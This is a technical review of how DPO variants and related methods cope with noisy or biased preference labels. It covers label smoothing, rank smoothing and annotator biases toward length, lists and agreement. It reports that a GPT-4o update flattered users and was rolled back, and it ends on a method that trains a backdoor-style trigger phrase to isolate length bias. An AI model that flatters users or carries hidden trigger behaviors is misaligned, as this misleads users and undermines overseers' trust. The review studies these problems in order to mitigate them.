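Suppose 80% of error-free labels would favor A, and the true flip rate is 20%, so that 68% of recorded labels favor A. The two losses then aim at the following values:

| ε used in training | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 68% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 73% |
| 0.2 (correct) | 61% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 57% | 95% |
| 0.35 | 55% | no finite margin |

Underestimating ε leaves robust DPO with part of the original error. Overestimating it is more dangerous, because the target quickly reaches certainty. Conservative DPO degrades gradually, but no positive ε brings its target closer to 80%. Liang and colleagues prove that robust DPO has the same solution on noisy and clean data only if ε matches the flip rate. They prove that conservative DPO does so only if ε is 0.5, which makes every target 50%, so the policy learns nothing.

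Developers rarely know the flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues treat it as known in their theory but tune it in practice. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless (HH) dataset, they tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and found that 0.1 worked best.

### Two formulas under one name

The two losses differ only by a sign and a rescaling, and some later papers confuse them. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) attribute "rDPO" to Chowdhury and colleagues but print the conservative formula, which has a plus sign. The original rDPO formula has a minus sign, as does the version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

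An appendix by Nishimori and colleagues also writes robust DPO with a plus sign instead of a minus, which makes it a rescaled copy of conservative DPO. Their formula for conservative DPO swaps the two weights, so with clean labels it would train the policy toward the rejected responses. Yet conservative DPO won 84.3% of comparisons in their clean-label test on HH, against 84.5% for plain DPO, so their code for conservative DPO probably differed from the printed formula. The results don't show which formula they used for robust DPO.

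*DARC* (2026) also uses the abbreviation "rDPO", but for a third loss, which minimizes the worst case over a range of possible label probabilities. If the probability that A is preferred could be anywhere from 70 to 90%, the worst case for a policy that favors A is 70%, so the loss uses 70% as its target. This loss therefore moves the target toward 50%, as conservative DPO does.

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes both methods for its widely used training library. Both take ε from a setting called `label_smoothing`, and a second setting selects the robust loss. This can add to the confusion, because the same value of 0.1 can make the policy either more cautious or more confident, depending on the selected loss.

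### Soft labels from vote shares

When several annotators judge the same pair, their votes can replace the assumed flip rate. If four of five choose A, the pair gets a soft label of 0.8. The loss equals plain DPO's loss averaged over the five votes, so it is lowest when the predicted probability that A is preferred matches the vote share. A majority vote discards the difference between a 3–2 split, which implies a margin of 0.4, and a 4–1 split, which implies 1.4.

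Small panels still produce false certainty. If 80% of all annotators would choose A, a panel of five will all choose A about a third of the time, and the target margin is then infinite. Adding one imaginary vote to each side turns 5–0 into 6–1, or 86% for A. Vote shares also don't distinguish mistakes from real differences in taste, and they reproduce any bias the annotators have in common.

Most datasets lack repeated votes, so some methods estimate each pair's uncertainty from the policy. Sun and colleagues' γ-PO requires the winner's reward to exceed the loser's by a target that is higher for pairs the policy separates clearly and lower for close ones. They describe this as label smoothing that adapts to each pair, and report an average gain of 4.4% over other methods on two chatbot benchmarks. Their derivation assumes the adjustment to the target is much smaller than the pair's reward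 margin. This assumption is least likely to hold for near ties, where the smoothing should matter most. The policy's confidence is also poor evidence about a label if the policy has learned the annotators' bias.

### Symmetric losses and ROPO

Symmetric losses need no estimate of ε. A loss $\ell$ is symmetric if $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)$ always equals the same constant $K$. Under random flips, the average loss is then

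$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon K$$

Random flips rescale a symmetric loss and shift it by a constant, so its minimum stays in the same place for any flip rate ε below one half. DPO's logistic loss is not symmetric, so Nishimori and colleagues replace it with one that is and call the method SymPO. Their two main choices are the sigmoid loss, $\sigma(-z)$, and the ramp loss, which falls linearly from 1 to 0 and is flat on both sides.

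SymPO discards information about how strong a preference is. The sigmoid loss is lowest at an infinite margin in A's favor, whether 55% or 95% of labels favor A. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that symmetric losses recover the order of responses but not the size of the rewards. The loss therefore protects against random flips but does not prevent overconfidence.

Changing the loss helps most when a network would otherwise memorise flipped labels. Nishimori and colleagues trained a small image network for 100 passes through 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the higher digit had the higher reward. With 30% of labels flipped, the network picked the higher digit in 66.2% of test pairs when trained with the ordinary logistic loss, 80.9% with the sigmoid loss and 82.2% with the ramp loss.

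Liang and colleagues' method, ROPO, mixes the two kinds of loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \frac{4\alpha^2}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\sigma(-z)$$

where $z$ is now the labelled winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. At their main setting, α = 14, the sigmoid term has 14 times the weight of the DPO term. The sigmoid term is bounded, but the DPO term is not, so the whole loss can still grow without limit.

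ROPO's mixture gives less weight than plain DPO to pairs where the policy strongly favours the labelled loser. Its weight peaks near a margin of zero, falls to 0.59 where the labelled winner is 2 points below the loser, and approaches 0.25 as that gap grows. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO term because it preserves degrees of preference, which they suggest could help avoid discrimination against minorities.

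ROPO also removes data, alternating between training the policy and dropping the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. For each dropped pair, the policy writes new responses, which ROPO labels as worse than the original ones. ROPO then adds the new pair with the lowest loss to the dataset. In a test on Reddit summaries, 60% of the pairs in the top 20% by ROPO's loss had flipped labels, compared with about 34% for DPO's loss.

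The new loss improved results more than filtering did in Liang and colleagues' experiments, although they call filtering the most effective part of the method. With 40% of labels flipped, the loss alone raised the win rate of Mistral-7B, an open-weight language model, from 82.7% to 86.3%, and adding filtering raised it to 88.1%. Adding the new responses then lowered it slightly, to 87.7%, though they helped at lower flip rates.

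Filtering by loss assumes that wrong labels have high loss. If annotators share a bias and the policy learns it, the correct labels have high loss instead, and the filter removes them.

### The equivalence lemma and errors that depend on content

An equivalence lemma by Nishimori and colleagues appears to extend SymPO to some structured errors. It replaces separate error rates for pairs with the better response first and pairs with it second by one constant rate. The proof swaps the two responses in each pair on a coin toss. Each swap reverses the sign of both the reward difference and the label, so the loss stays the same, while the random swapping averages the two error rates.

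Length bias is a useful test of how far this applies. Suppose a dataset always lists the longer response first, so a bias toward length looks like a bias toward the first position. With the true margin of 1 and the Gaussian errors from the bread example, but the bonus for the longer response reduced to 0.9, both error rates stay below one half, as the lemma requires. Labels are wrong in 44% of pairs where the shorter response is better and in 0.4% of pairs where the longer one is. If each case makes up half of the data, the lemma's formula gives an equivalent flip rate of 22%.

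Random flips at 22% would leave the longer response winning half of all comparisons, but in this dataset it wins 72%. The dataset's noise is therefore not equivalent to random flips, and a reward model that relies on length would learn that longer is better.

The proof fails at the averaging step. After the coin tosses, one can still tell from the response lengths which error rate applies to a pair. A symmetric loss in effect weights each pair by $1-2\varepsilon_x$, where $\varepsilon_x$ is that pair's flip rate. Here the pairs where the longer response is better count about nine times as much as the others. With the original bonus of 1.5, the other pairs have negative weight, so the loss favors the wrong response in each.

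The lemma covers an annotator who leans toward the first response, as long as the order of responses is random. It doesn't cover errors that depend on content, which Nishimori and colleagues list among their method's limitations.

### Unbiased alignment

A more recent method, UDPO, comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML in July 2026. For a pair whose labelled winner leads by $z$, the loss is

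$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UDPO}} = -\log\frac{e^{z}+a}{e^{z}+1}, \qquad a = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Multiplying the fraction by $1-\varepsilon$ gives $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(z)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-z)$. Apart from a constant, the loss is therefore the exact noisy-label likelihood from which Chowdhury and colleagues derived conservative DPO. They rejected that likelihood as biased, which is correct in the sense that its average over flips differs from the clean loss. Wang and colleagues call it unbiased, which is also correct in the sense that its minimum is in the right place.

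UDPO has the same target as robust DPO, $(p-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, cut off at 0 and 1. It behaves better during training because the loss never exceeds $-\log a$ and the gradient approaches zero when the policy's preference strongly contradicts the label. But the maximum gradient also shrinks as ε grows, to a third of plain DPO's at ε = 0.2, so a variant, α-UDPO, rescales the loss to compensate.

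Wang and colleagues also prove that overestimating ε does no harm if the true preference is certain, meaning that every error-free label would favor the same response. This guarantee would solve the problem of the unknown flip rate, but it fails where people's preferences differ. If annotators make no mistakes and split 60–40 on a matter of taste, setting ε to 0.4 gives a target of 100% for the more popular response.

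The result extends to flip rates that vary between pairs if ε is set at or above the highest rate. The extension keeps the assumption of certainty and also requires every flip rate to be below one half.

### Results under random flips

The first test of robust DPO used the kind of noise it assumes. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model to complete film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward and flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps on the noisy data, the average reward was 0.99 for robust DPO, 0.88 for plain DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. Plain DPO trained on clean data also reached 0.99.

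Smoothing did help when the team trained a separate reward model and then applied reinforcement learning. The average reward was 0.78 with ordinary labels, 0.87 with smoothed labels and 0.94 with the robust correction.

Later papers measured how often a language-model judge preferred the trained policy's responses to a fixed set of alternatives. Each table cell gives this win rate with no added flips, then with 40% of labels flipped. The alternatives and judges differ between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

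| Data and policy | DPO | Conservative | Robust | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B | 90.6 → 82.7 | 76.3 → 58.9 | 87.0 → 83.2 | ROPO: 91.1 → 87.7 |
| Reddit summaries, Llama-2-7B | 56.8 → 35.2 | 52.2 → 43.0 | 54.8 → 46.0 | ROPO: 78.8 → 79.2 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3.2-3B | 60.3 → 55.5 | 60.2 → 54.4 | 60.4 → 55.2 | SymPO (sigmoid): 63.3 → 60.7 |
| HH, Llama-3.2-3B | 85.4 → 69.8 | 85.3 → 70.9 | 88.0 → 84.4 | UDPO: 90.8 → 85.6 |
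| Reddit summaries, Llama-3.2-3B | 72.2 → 56.1 | 69.6 → 57.0 | 85.9 → 77.3 | UDPO: 86.3 → 77.2 |

The first two rows come from Liang and colleagues, the third from Nishimori and colleagues, and the last two from Wang and colleagues. Conservative DPO clearly beats plain DPO under heavy noise in only one row and does much worse in another. This fits the theory, since conservative DPO adds to the effect of the flips.

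The results for robust DPO vary more than expected. With 40% of the labels flipped on HH, Wang and colleagues found it 14.6 points ahead of plain DPO, while Nishimori and colleagues found a difference of 0.1 points with a model of the same size. If Nishimori and colleagues ran the formula printed in their paper, they tested a rescaled conservative loss, which would explain why their two smoothing baselines scored the same. The teams also used different judges and opponents, and Wang and colleagues tuned every baseline.

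New methods do well in their inventors' tests, but tolerance of noise may not fully explain their results. ROPO led plain DPO by 22 points on Reddit summaries before researchers flipped any labels. Liang and colleagues attribute such leads to noise already in the data, though ROPO also trains on new pairs that DPO doesn't use. UDPO was not always the best. On the noisy Reddit summaries in the last row, Dr.DPO, which combines DPO with a method for coping with shifts in the data, beat it with 82.9%.

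### A bias that every annotator shares

All of these experiments flipped labels at random. In the bread example, where every annotator gives the longer response B a bonus, only 24% of labels favor the better response A, compared with 92% without the bonus. The table shows the preference that each loss would reach with unlimited labels for this pair.

| Loss | Learned chance that A wins |
|---|---|
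| Plain DPO, or soft labels from vote shares | 24% |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 | 29% |
| Robust DPO or UDPO, ε = 0.1 | 18% |
| ROPO's loss, α = 14 | 3% |
| SymPO | 0% |

Training with any of these losses ranks B higher, which is the wrong order. Conservative DPO comes closest to the truth, while the losses designed to remove noise move further from it because they treat the 24% of labels that are correct as the errors.

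With any other ε below one half, smoothing can still correct how strongly the policy prefers a response, but not which response it prefers. The targets of conservative and robust DPO both rise linearly with $p$ and equal 50% when $p$ is 50%, so a response with a minority of the labels always has a target below 50%.

Lowering the model's confidence still helps somewhat when it prefers the wrong response. With β at 0.5, plain DPO multiplies the probability ratio of B to A by 10 compared with the reference policy. Conservative DPO multiplies it by about 6, and robust DPO by 22. Smoothing limits the damage from biased pairs, but it also weakens the correct preferences learned from accurate ones.

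Measuring the overall error rate would not help. In the earlier example dataset, where this bonus makes 38% of all labels wrong, conservative DPO with ε set to 0.38 has a target probability of 44% for A. Robust DPO's formula gives an impossible probability of −58%, so training would push the preference for B higher without limit.

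## Smoothing reward scores by rank

The losses above use labels that record only which response won. Some datasets instead give every response in a group a numerical score, and one extreme score can determine what the policy learns from the whole group. Rank smoothing limits this effect by replacing each score with a value based on its rank in the group. Wang introduced it in October 2025, in the first version of the ADPO (Anchored DPO) paper.

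### From scores to a training target

Suppose $P$ responses to one prompt have the noisy scores $s_1, \dots, s_P$. Rank smoothing turns these into target probabilities in four steps:

1. Place a Gaussian bell curve on each score and average the curves. The result, called a kernel density estimate, is a smoothed histogram of the group's scores.
2. For each score, find the share of this smoothed distribution that lies below it. This share is the score's cumulative position, a number between 0 and 1.
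3. Convert each position $u$ to its logit, $\log\frac{u}{1-u}$, which spreads out positions near the two ends.
4. Apply a softmax to the logits, which gives probabilities that add up to one.

The position in the second step is

$$\hat F(s_i) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_i - s_j}{h}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard Gaussian below $z$, and $h$ is the width of the bell curves. Wang sets $h$ to $P^{-1/5}$ times the standard deviation of the scores, a common choice known as Scott's rule. With a width near zero, only the order of the scores would matter. Wider curves give similar scores similar positions.

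ADPO then trains the policy toward this target, with the policy's log-ratios divided by a temperature $\tau$.

### One extreme score in a group of four

The table below extends the bread example with two weaker responses, C and D, so that the true rewards of A, B, C and D are 2, 1, 0 and −1. It compares the target probabilities from a plain softmax on the raw scores with those from rank smoothing, with both softmax temperatures at 1. In the second case, an error raises D's score from −1 to 20. In the third, B gets the 1.5-point length bonus from the earlier examples.

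| Scores | Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Raw | 64% | 24% | 9% | 3% |
| Accurate | Rank smoothing | 67% | 22% | 8% | 3% |
| D scores 20 | Raw | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| D scores 20 | Rank smoothing | 8% | 7% | 6% | 79% |
| B gets a bonus of 1.5 | Raw | 35% | 58% | 5% | 2% |
| B gets a bonus of 1.5 | Rank smoothing | 34% | 54% | 8% | 3% |

With accurate scores, the two methods give nearly the same probabilities. With the outlier, rank smoothing still gives the worst response the highest probability, but it leaves some for the others. Raising D's score from 20 to 20 million would barely change its 79% probability.

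Statisticians call this property bounded influence, meaning that a single observation can move the result only by a limited amount, however extreme it is. Here the bound follows from the formula for the position. Each score lies in the middle of its own bell curve, so half of that curve is always below it and half above. A position therefore stays between $1/(2P)$ and $1 - 1/(2P)$, and a logit can never exceed $\log(2P-1)$, which is about 1.9 in a group of four and 2.7 in a group of eight. Wang compares the effect to Winsorization, which replaces extreme values with a less extreme cutoff.

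A softmax on raw scores also limits an outlier's effect, so the bound from rank smoothing is less of an advantage than it appears. No response can receive more than 100% of the target, and the gradient on each log-ratio is the difference between two probabilities, divided by $\tau$. In the example, the outlier raises D's target by 97 percentage points with raw scores and by 76 with rank smoothing, so rank smoothing removes about a fifth of the error.

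It also brings the other responses' targets closer together. With accurate scores, A's target is eight times C's, but with the outlier it is only 1.4 times C's. Scott's rule sets the width of the bell curves using the standard deviation, which is sensitive to outliers, so D's extreme score makes the curves about seven times wider. The other three scores are then close together relative to that width. Exact ranks, with no smoothing, would give A 18% instead of 8% and keep it well ahead of C.

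Outliers are common enough for this to matter. If each score has a 5% chance of being an outlier, as in the Gaussian mixture described earlier, 34% of groups of eight contain at least one.

### The size of the differences disappears

The width of the bell curves is proportional to the spread of the scores, so multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the target. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change it either. This helps when one annotator uses the whole scale from 1 to 10 and another uses only 6 to 8.

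However, rank smoothing also removes the difference between a clear preference and a near tie. The scores 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.01 produce the same target as 2, 1, 0 and −1, which gives the first response 67%. A softmax on the first set of raw scores would give each response about 25%. If four responses are equally good, rank smoothing still gives one of them a large lead.

In a group of two, the difference between the scores cancels out of the formula, so the higher-scoring response always gets 87% of the target. For preference pairs, rank smoothing at this temperature is therefore the same as conservative DPO with ε at about 0.13. It differs from label smoothing only in groups of three or more.

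### Results on a simulated task

Wang tested the transform on a contextual bandit, a task in which a policy receives information, picks one item from a group and faces no later consequences. The policy had 256 parameters, and each group had eight items. The errors in the scores were drawn from Gaussian mixtures and Student-t distributions. The table gives the average probability that each trained policy assigned to the best item, which would be 0.125 with random guessing.

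| Method | Clean | Moderate noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADPO with rank smoothing | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| ADPO on pairs, with soft labels | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| "Standard DPO" baseline | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

Rank smoothing had a clear lead only under heavy noise. Under moderate noise, it did worse than the pairwise variant and ADPO on raw group scores, the latter of which reached 0.60. Wang therefore recommended the pairwise variant by default and rank smoothing for heavy contamination.

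The evidence for the second recommendation is thin. Only the moderate-noise results cover ten random seeds, so the lead of 0.68 to 0.61 comes from one run of each method. Rank smoothing also did better under heavy noise than with clean scores, which is odd because adding errors can't make scores more informative. Chance variation between runs could explain this. The paper's summary also conflicts with its table. The summary gives the pairwise variant 0.62 to 0.72 with clean scores and moderate noise, but the clean result in the table is 0.58.

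Wang's explanation for why the pairwise variant did worse under heavy noise is also questionable. This variant turns the difference between two scores into a soft label $q$ and samples pairs in proportion to $q(1-q)$, so it favors pairs with close scores. According to Wang, outliers corrupt this sampling and training wastes updates on bad pairs. But a pair with one extreme score has a $q$ near 0 or 1, so its sampling weight is close to zero. At a difference of 20 the weight is about two billionths, compared with 0.20 at a difference of 1. The sampling rule should therefore screen out most outliers, which may be why the pairwise variant lost so little under heavy noise.

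The same rule does not protect against a shared bias. In the bread example, the length bonus makes the pair look like a close comparison, so the pair's sampling weight rises from 0.20 to about 0.24, near the maximum of 0.25.

The first version also includes tests on CartPole and LunarLander, simple control problems in which a policy balances a pole or lands a spacecraft. Anchored training beat the baseline by 15 to 29% when preferences between whole attempts were noisy. These tests provide evidence about anchoring and soft labels, but little evidence about rank smoothing.

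### The reference policy and the baseline

Both ADPO variants beat the baseline by a wide margin, but two features of the experiment could explain much of that margin. First, the reference policy started near the true answer. A policy that stays close to such a reference can do well even if it learns little from noisy scores.

In a later version, Wang trained the reference policy for 30 steps on clean data and acknowledged that this might be an unfair advantage. With a random reference policy, ADPO still gained 8 to 15%, compared with up to 79% in the main experiments. Wang concludes that the structure of anchoring matters more than the quality of the reference. The drop suggests that quality matters a good deal, though it doesn't explain all of the gains. Replacing the reference with the current policy every five passes through the data improved results in three of four noisy settings, which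 supports Wang's view.

Second, the "standard DPO" baseline had no reference policy. DPO as Rafailov and colleagues defined it does have one. Write $\ell$ for the log-probability that the policy gives a response and $\ell^{\text{ref}}$ for the one that the reference policy gives it. With hard labels, the pairwise ADPO loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{(\ell_w - \ell_w^{\text{ref}}) - (\ell_l - \ell_l^{\text{ref}})}{\tau}\right)$$

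which is exactly the DPO loss with $\beta = 1/\tau$. Wang argues that the two methods differ because ADPO subtracts the reference from each response before comparing them, while DPO subtracts it from the difference. For a pair, both calculations give the same number.

The baseline row therefore mainly shows what happens to DPO without its reference policy. For heavy noise, the later version's guide to choosing a method recommends pairwise ADPO with hard labels, with an expected gain of 62 to 79%. By this algebra, this is ordinary DPO. That would fit the earlier point that a binary label does not depend on how extreme an error is.

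### Raw scores in the later version

The later version replaced the first experiment with 12 scenarios in groups of four. They covered Gaussian noise with outliers, Cauchy noise, label flips, and differences between training and test data. Raw scores beat rank smoothing in all but one scenario, and Wang's guide now recommends raw scores when the type of noise is unknown.

This is a substantial change from the first version, in which rank smoothing was the main defense against heavy noise. Part of the reason may be that a softmax already bounds the raw scores. Even with Cauchy noise, averages of target probabilities stabilize as the number of groups grows, because no target can exceed one. Rank smoothing then helps less, and it still loses information about the size of the differences between scores.

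Rank smoothing was also harder to tune. Wang tested two temperatures, setting each to 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. The pairwise variant gave the best item a probability between 0.61 and 0.62 in all 16 combinations, while rank smoothing gave it between 0.37 and 0.55. A developer who picked the wrong temperatures could lose more than rank smoothing gained over the pairwise variant in the first version's heavy-noise test.

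In one family of scenarios, called "adversarial", a program flipped labels at a set rate. This produces independent random noise, so these scenarios don't test against structured noise, although their name suggests they do.

### A bias that changes the order survives

Every step of rank smoothing preserves the order of the scores. A higher score has a higher cumulative position, which gives it a higher logit and a larger share of the softmax. If a bias puts a worse response ahead of a better one, the worse response therefore still gets the higher target probability.

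In the third case in the table, B's length bonus raises its score above A's, and rank smoothing only lowers B's target from 58% to 54%. The bonus is small compared with the spread of the scores, so B's score does not look like an outlier.

A smaller bias does less harm. If B's bonus were below one point, A would still rank first, and a method based on exact ranks would completely remove the bonus's effect. Rank smoothing would remove only part of it, because the smoothed positions still depend on the distances between scores.

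Rank smoothing can make a shared bias much worse when responses are nearly tied. Suppose four responses are equally good, but every scorer adds bonuses of 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, from longest to shortest. The longest response's target is 25.4% with raw scores, barely above an even share, but 67% with rank smoothing. Independent errors larger than the bonuses would weaken this effect, but a reward model or other automatic scorer may have very little independent error. In that case, rank smoothing would turn the scorer's small, consistent length bias into a strong one in the trained policy.

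Wang did not test any of this. In the first version, Wang acknowledges that the experiments left out some kinds of noise that real preference data may contain, namely annotator-specific biases, adversarial attacks and semantic ambiguity. In the later version, Wang adds drift over time to the list and argues that anchoring cancels some annotator biases, a claim that does not depend on rank smoothing.

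### Huber losses and reweighting

Wang suggests that estimators designed for outliers, such as Huber losses and iteratively reweighted least squares, might improve on rank smoothing, but does not try them. Both are standard tools in statistics. For a residual $r$, the gap between an observed score and its estimate, the Huber loss is

$$\rho_\delta(r) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 r^2 & \text{if } |r| \le \delta \\ \delta\left(|r| - \tfrac12\delta\right) & \text{if } |r| > \delta \end{cases}$$

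The loss is quadratic for small residuals, as in ordinary least squares. It grows linearly once a residual passes the threshold $\delta$, so the observation's influence on the fit stops increasing.

Suppose four annotators score one response at 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 20. The mean is 6.5. With $\delta = 0.5$, the Huber estimate is 2.17, and it would still be 2.17 if the last score were 2,000. Unlike rank smoothing, Huber estimation keeps the original scale, so a near tie between two responses remains a near tie.

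Iteratively reweighted least squares is one way to compute this estimate. It starts from a rough guess, such as the median, and gives each score a weight of 1 if its residual $r$ satisfies $|r| \le \delta$, and $\delta/|r|$ otherwise. It then takes the weighted average as the new guess and repeats until the guess stops changing. In the example, the score of 20 ends up with a weight of 0.03.

These methods compare each score with a reference value. If every response has only one score, the reference has to be a reward model's prediction. If that model has learned a bias, biased scores will have small residuals.

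They also assume that most scores are accurate. If every annotator adds 1.5 points to a long response, the residuals stay the same and the estimate rises by 1.5. If only some annotators have the bias, the result can be worse than a plain average. Suppose the true reward is 2 and three of four annotators add the bonus, so that the scores are 3.4, 3.5, 3.6 and 2.0. The mean is 3.13, but the Huber estimate is 3.33, because the Huber estimator treats the one accurate score as an outlier and gives it less weight.

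*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies a related reweighting to preference pairs. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks differently from the label, and FocalPO gives them less. The motive was efficiency, since earlier work had found that DPO training rarely corrects such pairs. Like ROPO's filter, the change would reduce the effect of mislabeled pairs, or of correct labels that contradict a bias the policy has learned.

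Another option is to avoid scores. Tang and Feng, in *Beyond Pairwise*, train language models directly on choices among several responses and on rankings of the best few, using a framework that includes DPO as a special case. People who rank responses can't give extreme scores, but they can still rank a long, weaker response first.

Neither of these methods uses Wang's transform. The first version of the ADPO paper described plans to test on Anthropic's HH dataset and OpenAI's summarisation data. The later version, with 12 scenarios, still listed human preference data as future work. No test of rank smoothing on human preferences appears to have followed.

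## Biases that most annotators share

Neither label smoothing nor rank smoothing can correct a bias that ranks the worse response first. The best-documented biases of this kind favor long answers, lists, a confident tone and agreement with the user. They are usually mild in the labels, but training can make them much stronger in the policy. Correcting them requires information that the labels don't contain.

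### Length and formatting

PRISM is a public dataset from late 2023, in which people from many countries talked to 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 of these answers, rated by 1,396 participants, comparing answers to the same message and controlling for the model and the display order. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with a rating 5.56 points higher, and the same increase in the use of lists and headings went with a rating 1.93 points higher. Length predicted ratings better than any of the other 11 features measured, including relevance to the message (3.69 points). The association between length and rating was weaker, at 1.84 points, in later turns, where participants compared two answers from the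 same model.

Participants also described longer answers as more factual and informative, but these descriptions had almost no association with the density of numbers and names in an answer. This suggests that people partly use length as a sign of quality.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for influential features without choosing them in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents the difference between two responses using about four of 32 features. They then used a language model to describe each feature and a regression to estimate its effect on the win rate, holding length constant. On Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two chatbots' answers and vote, headings, lists and bold text raised a response's win rate by 19 percentage points.

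Effects vary between datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports only a modest preference for longer responses, in data where most pairs had responses of similar length.

### Confidence and agreement

In Anthropic's HH dataset, Movva and colleagues found that responses which expressed uncertainty or deflected the question had a win rate 14 points lower. On Reddit, definitive and unqualified answers had a win rate 8 points higher. But in PRISM, definitive opinions had a win rate 8 points lower, so the preference for confidence seems to depend on the subject. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, so their results don't show whether the confident responses deserved to win. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tom Hosking and colleagues, which found that people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are.

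Agreement with the user is harder to assess, because agreeing with a correct claim is not flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to score how much each response agreed with it. The model matched human judgments about 92% of the time. It was applied to HH, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, in which annotators from five countries compare four responses at a time.

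In HH, annotators preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in HH and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment.

Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. In HH, the gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and only 3.4 for invalid claims about morals or relationships. Chatbot Arena showed the opposite pattern, with gaps of 14.2 points for valid factual claims and 23.4 for invalid moral ones. In Community Alignment, annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable response when the moral claim was invalid. Annotators therefore don't always reward flattery, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims could still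 teach a model that agreement in general earns reward.

### How training strengthens a mild taste

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a popular collection of training data for reward models. When only one response in a pair had a list, the label favored that response 65.5% of the time. If the responses were otherwise equal, the list would add 0.64 to a response's score in the Bradley–Terry model. With a bonus of that size, labels would be wrong more than half the time only when the response without a list is better by less than 0.64.

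The effect on the policy can be much larger, because the best policy for a given reward multiplies each answer's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. When β is 0.1, a bonus of 0.64 multiplies the odds of a list over an equally good plain answer by about 600. A policy trained on the choices of annotators who prefer lists two times in three can therefore use lists almost every time.

Reward models can add biases of their own. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote responses to add one feature at a time (length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while trying to keep everything else the same. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. On average, a feature's presence correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. For vagueness and jargon, reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. The exception was lists, which people liked about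 as much as the reward models did.

*PRISM-X* (2026), a later study with some of the PRISM participants, measured how fine-tuning on people's preferences changed the policy itself. Responses became about 300 characters longer, from a baseline of about 880, and their sycophancy score rose from 2.2 to 2.7. Length and sycophancy also predicted which responses people preferred.

### The GPT-4o rollback

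OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favor agreeable responses. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not report how much each change contributed.

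Before release, automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. A trial that measures whether users like a model is weak evidence against flattery, because flattery can raise ratings in the trial as well as in training.

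### Why labels cannot identify a shared bias

Suppose every annotator adds a bonus $b$ to a response's true reward $r$. The Bradley–Terry model then gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big((r_A + b_A) - (r_B + b_B)\big)$$

The labels depend only on the sums. In the bread example, a 1-point lead for A and a 1.5-point bonus for B produce the same labels as a half-point lead for B and no bonus. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) makes the general point that a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from one that matters in preference data, however large the sample.

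Controlled pairs can show that a feature changes people's choices when the content stays the same, but not whether it should. For example, a list may be easier to follow than a paragraph with the same facts, in which case preferring the list is reasonable.

For factual questions, an answer key can show whether a shared preference, such as one for confident responses, leads annotators to choose wrong answers. Experts can help where there is no answer key, though they may share the annotators' tastes. A developer can also decide that a feature should not count. For example, OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, even if most users enjoy it.

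### CNRPO

Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, propose a training method for developers who can name a bias and collect examples of it. They call it content-aware noise-resilient preference optimisation, or CNRPO. The developer doesn't need to know how many labels the bias affects. For a bias toward length, the method works as follows:

1. Build a small auxiliary dataset in which the bias is common. Afzali and colleagues took the pairs with the largest differences in length, labelled the longer response as the winner, and mixed in ordinary pairs.
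2. Add a trigger phrase to every prompt in this dataset and train the policy on it with DPO. The policy learns to write long answers when the trigger is present. This borrows the technique of a backdoor attack, which hides unwanted behavior behind a secret phrase.
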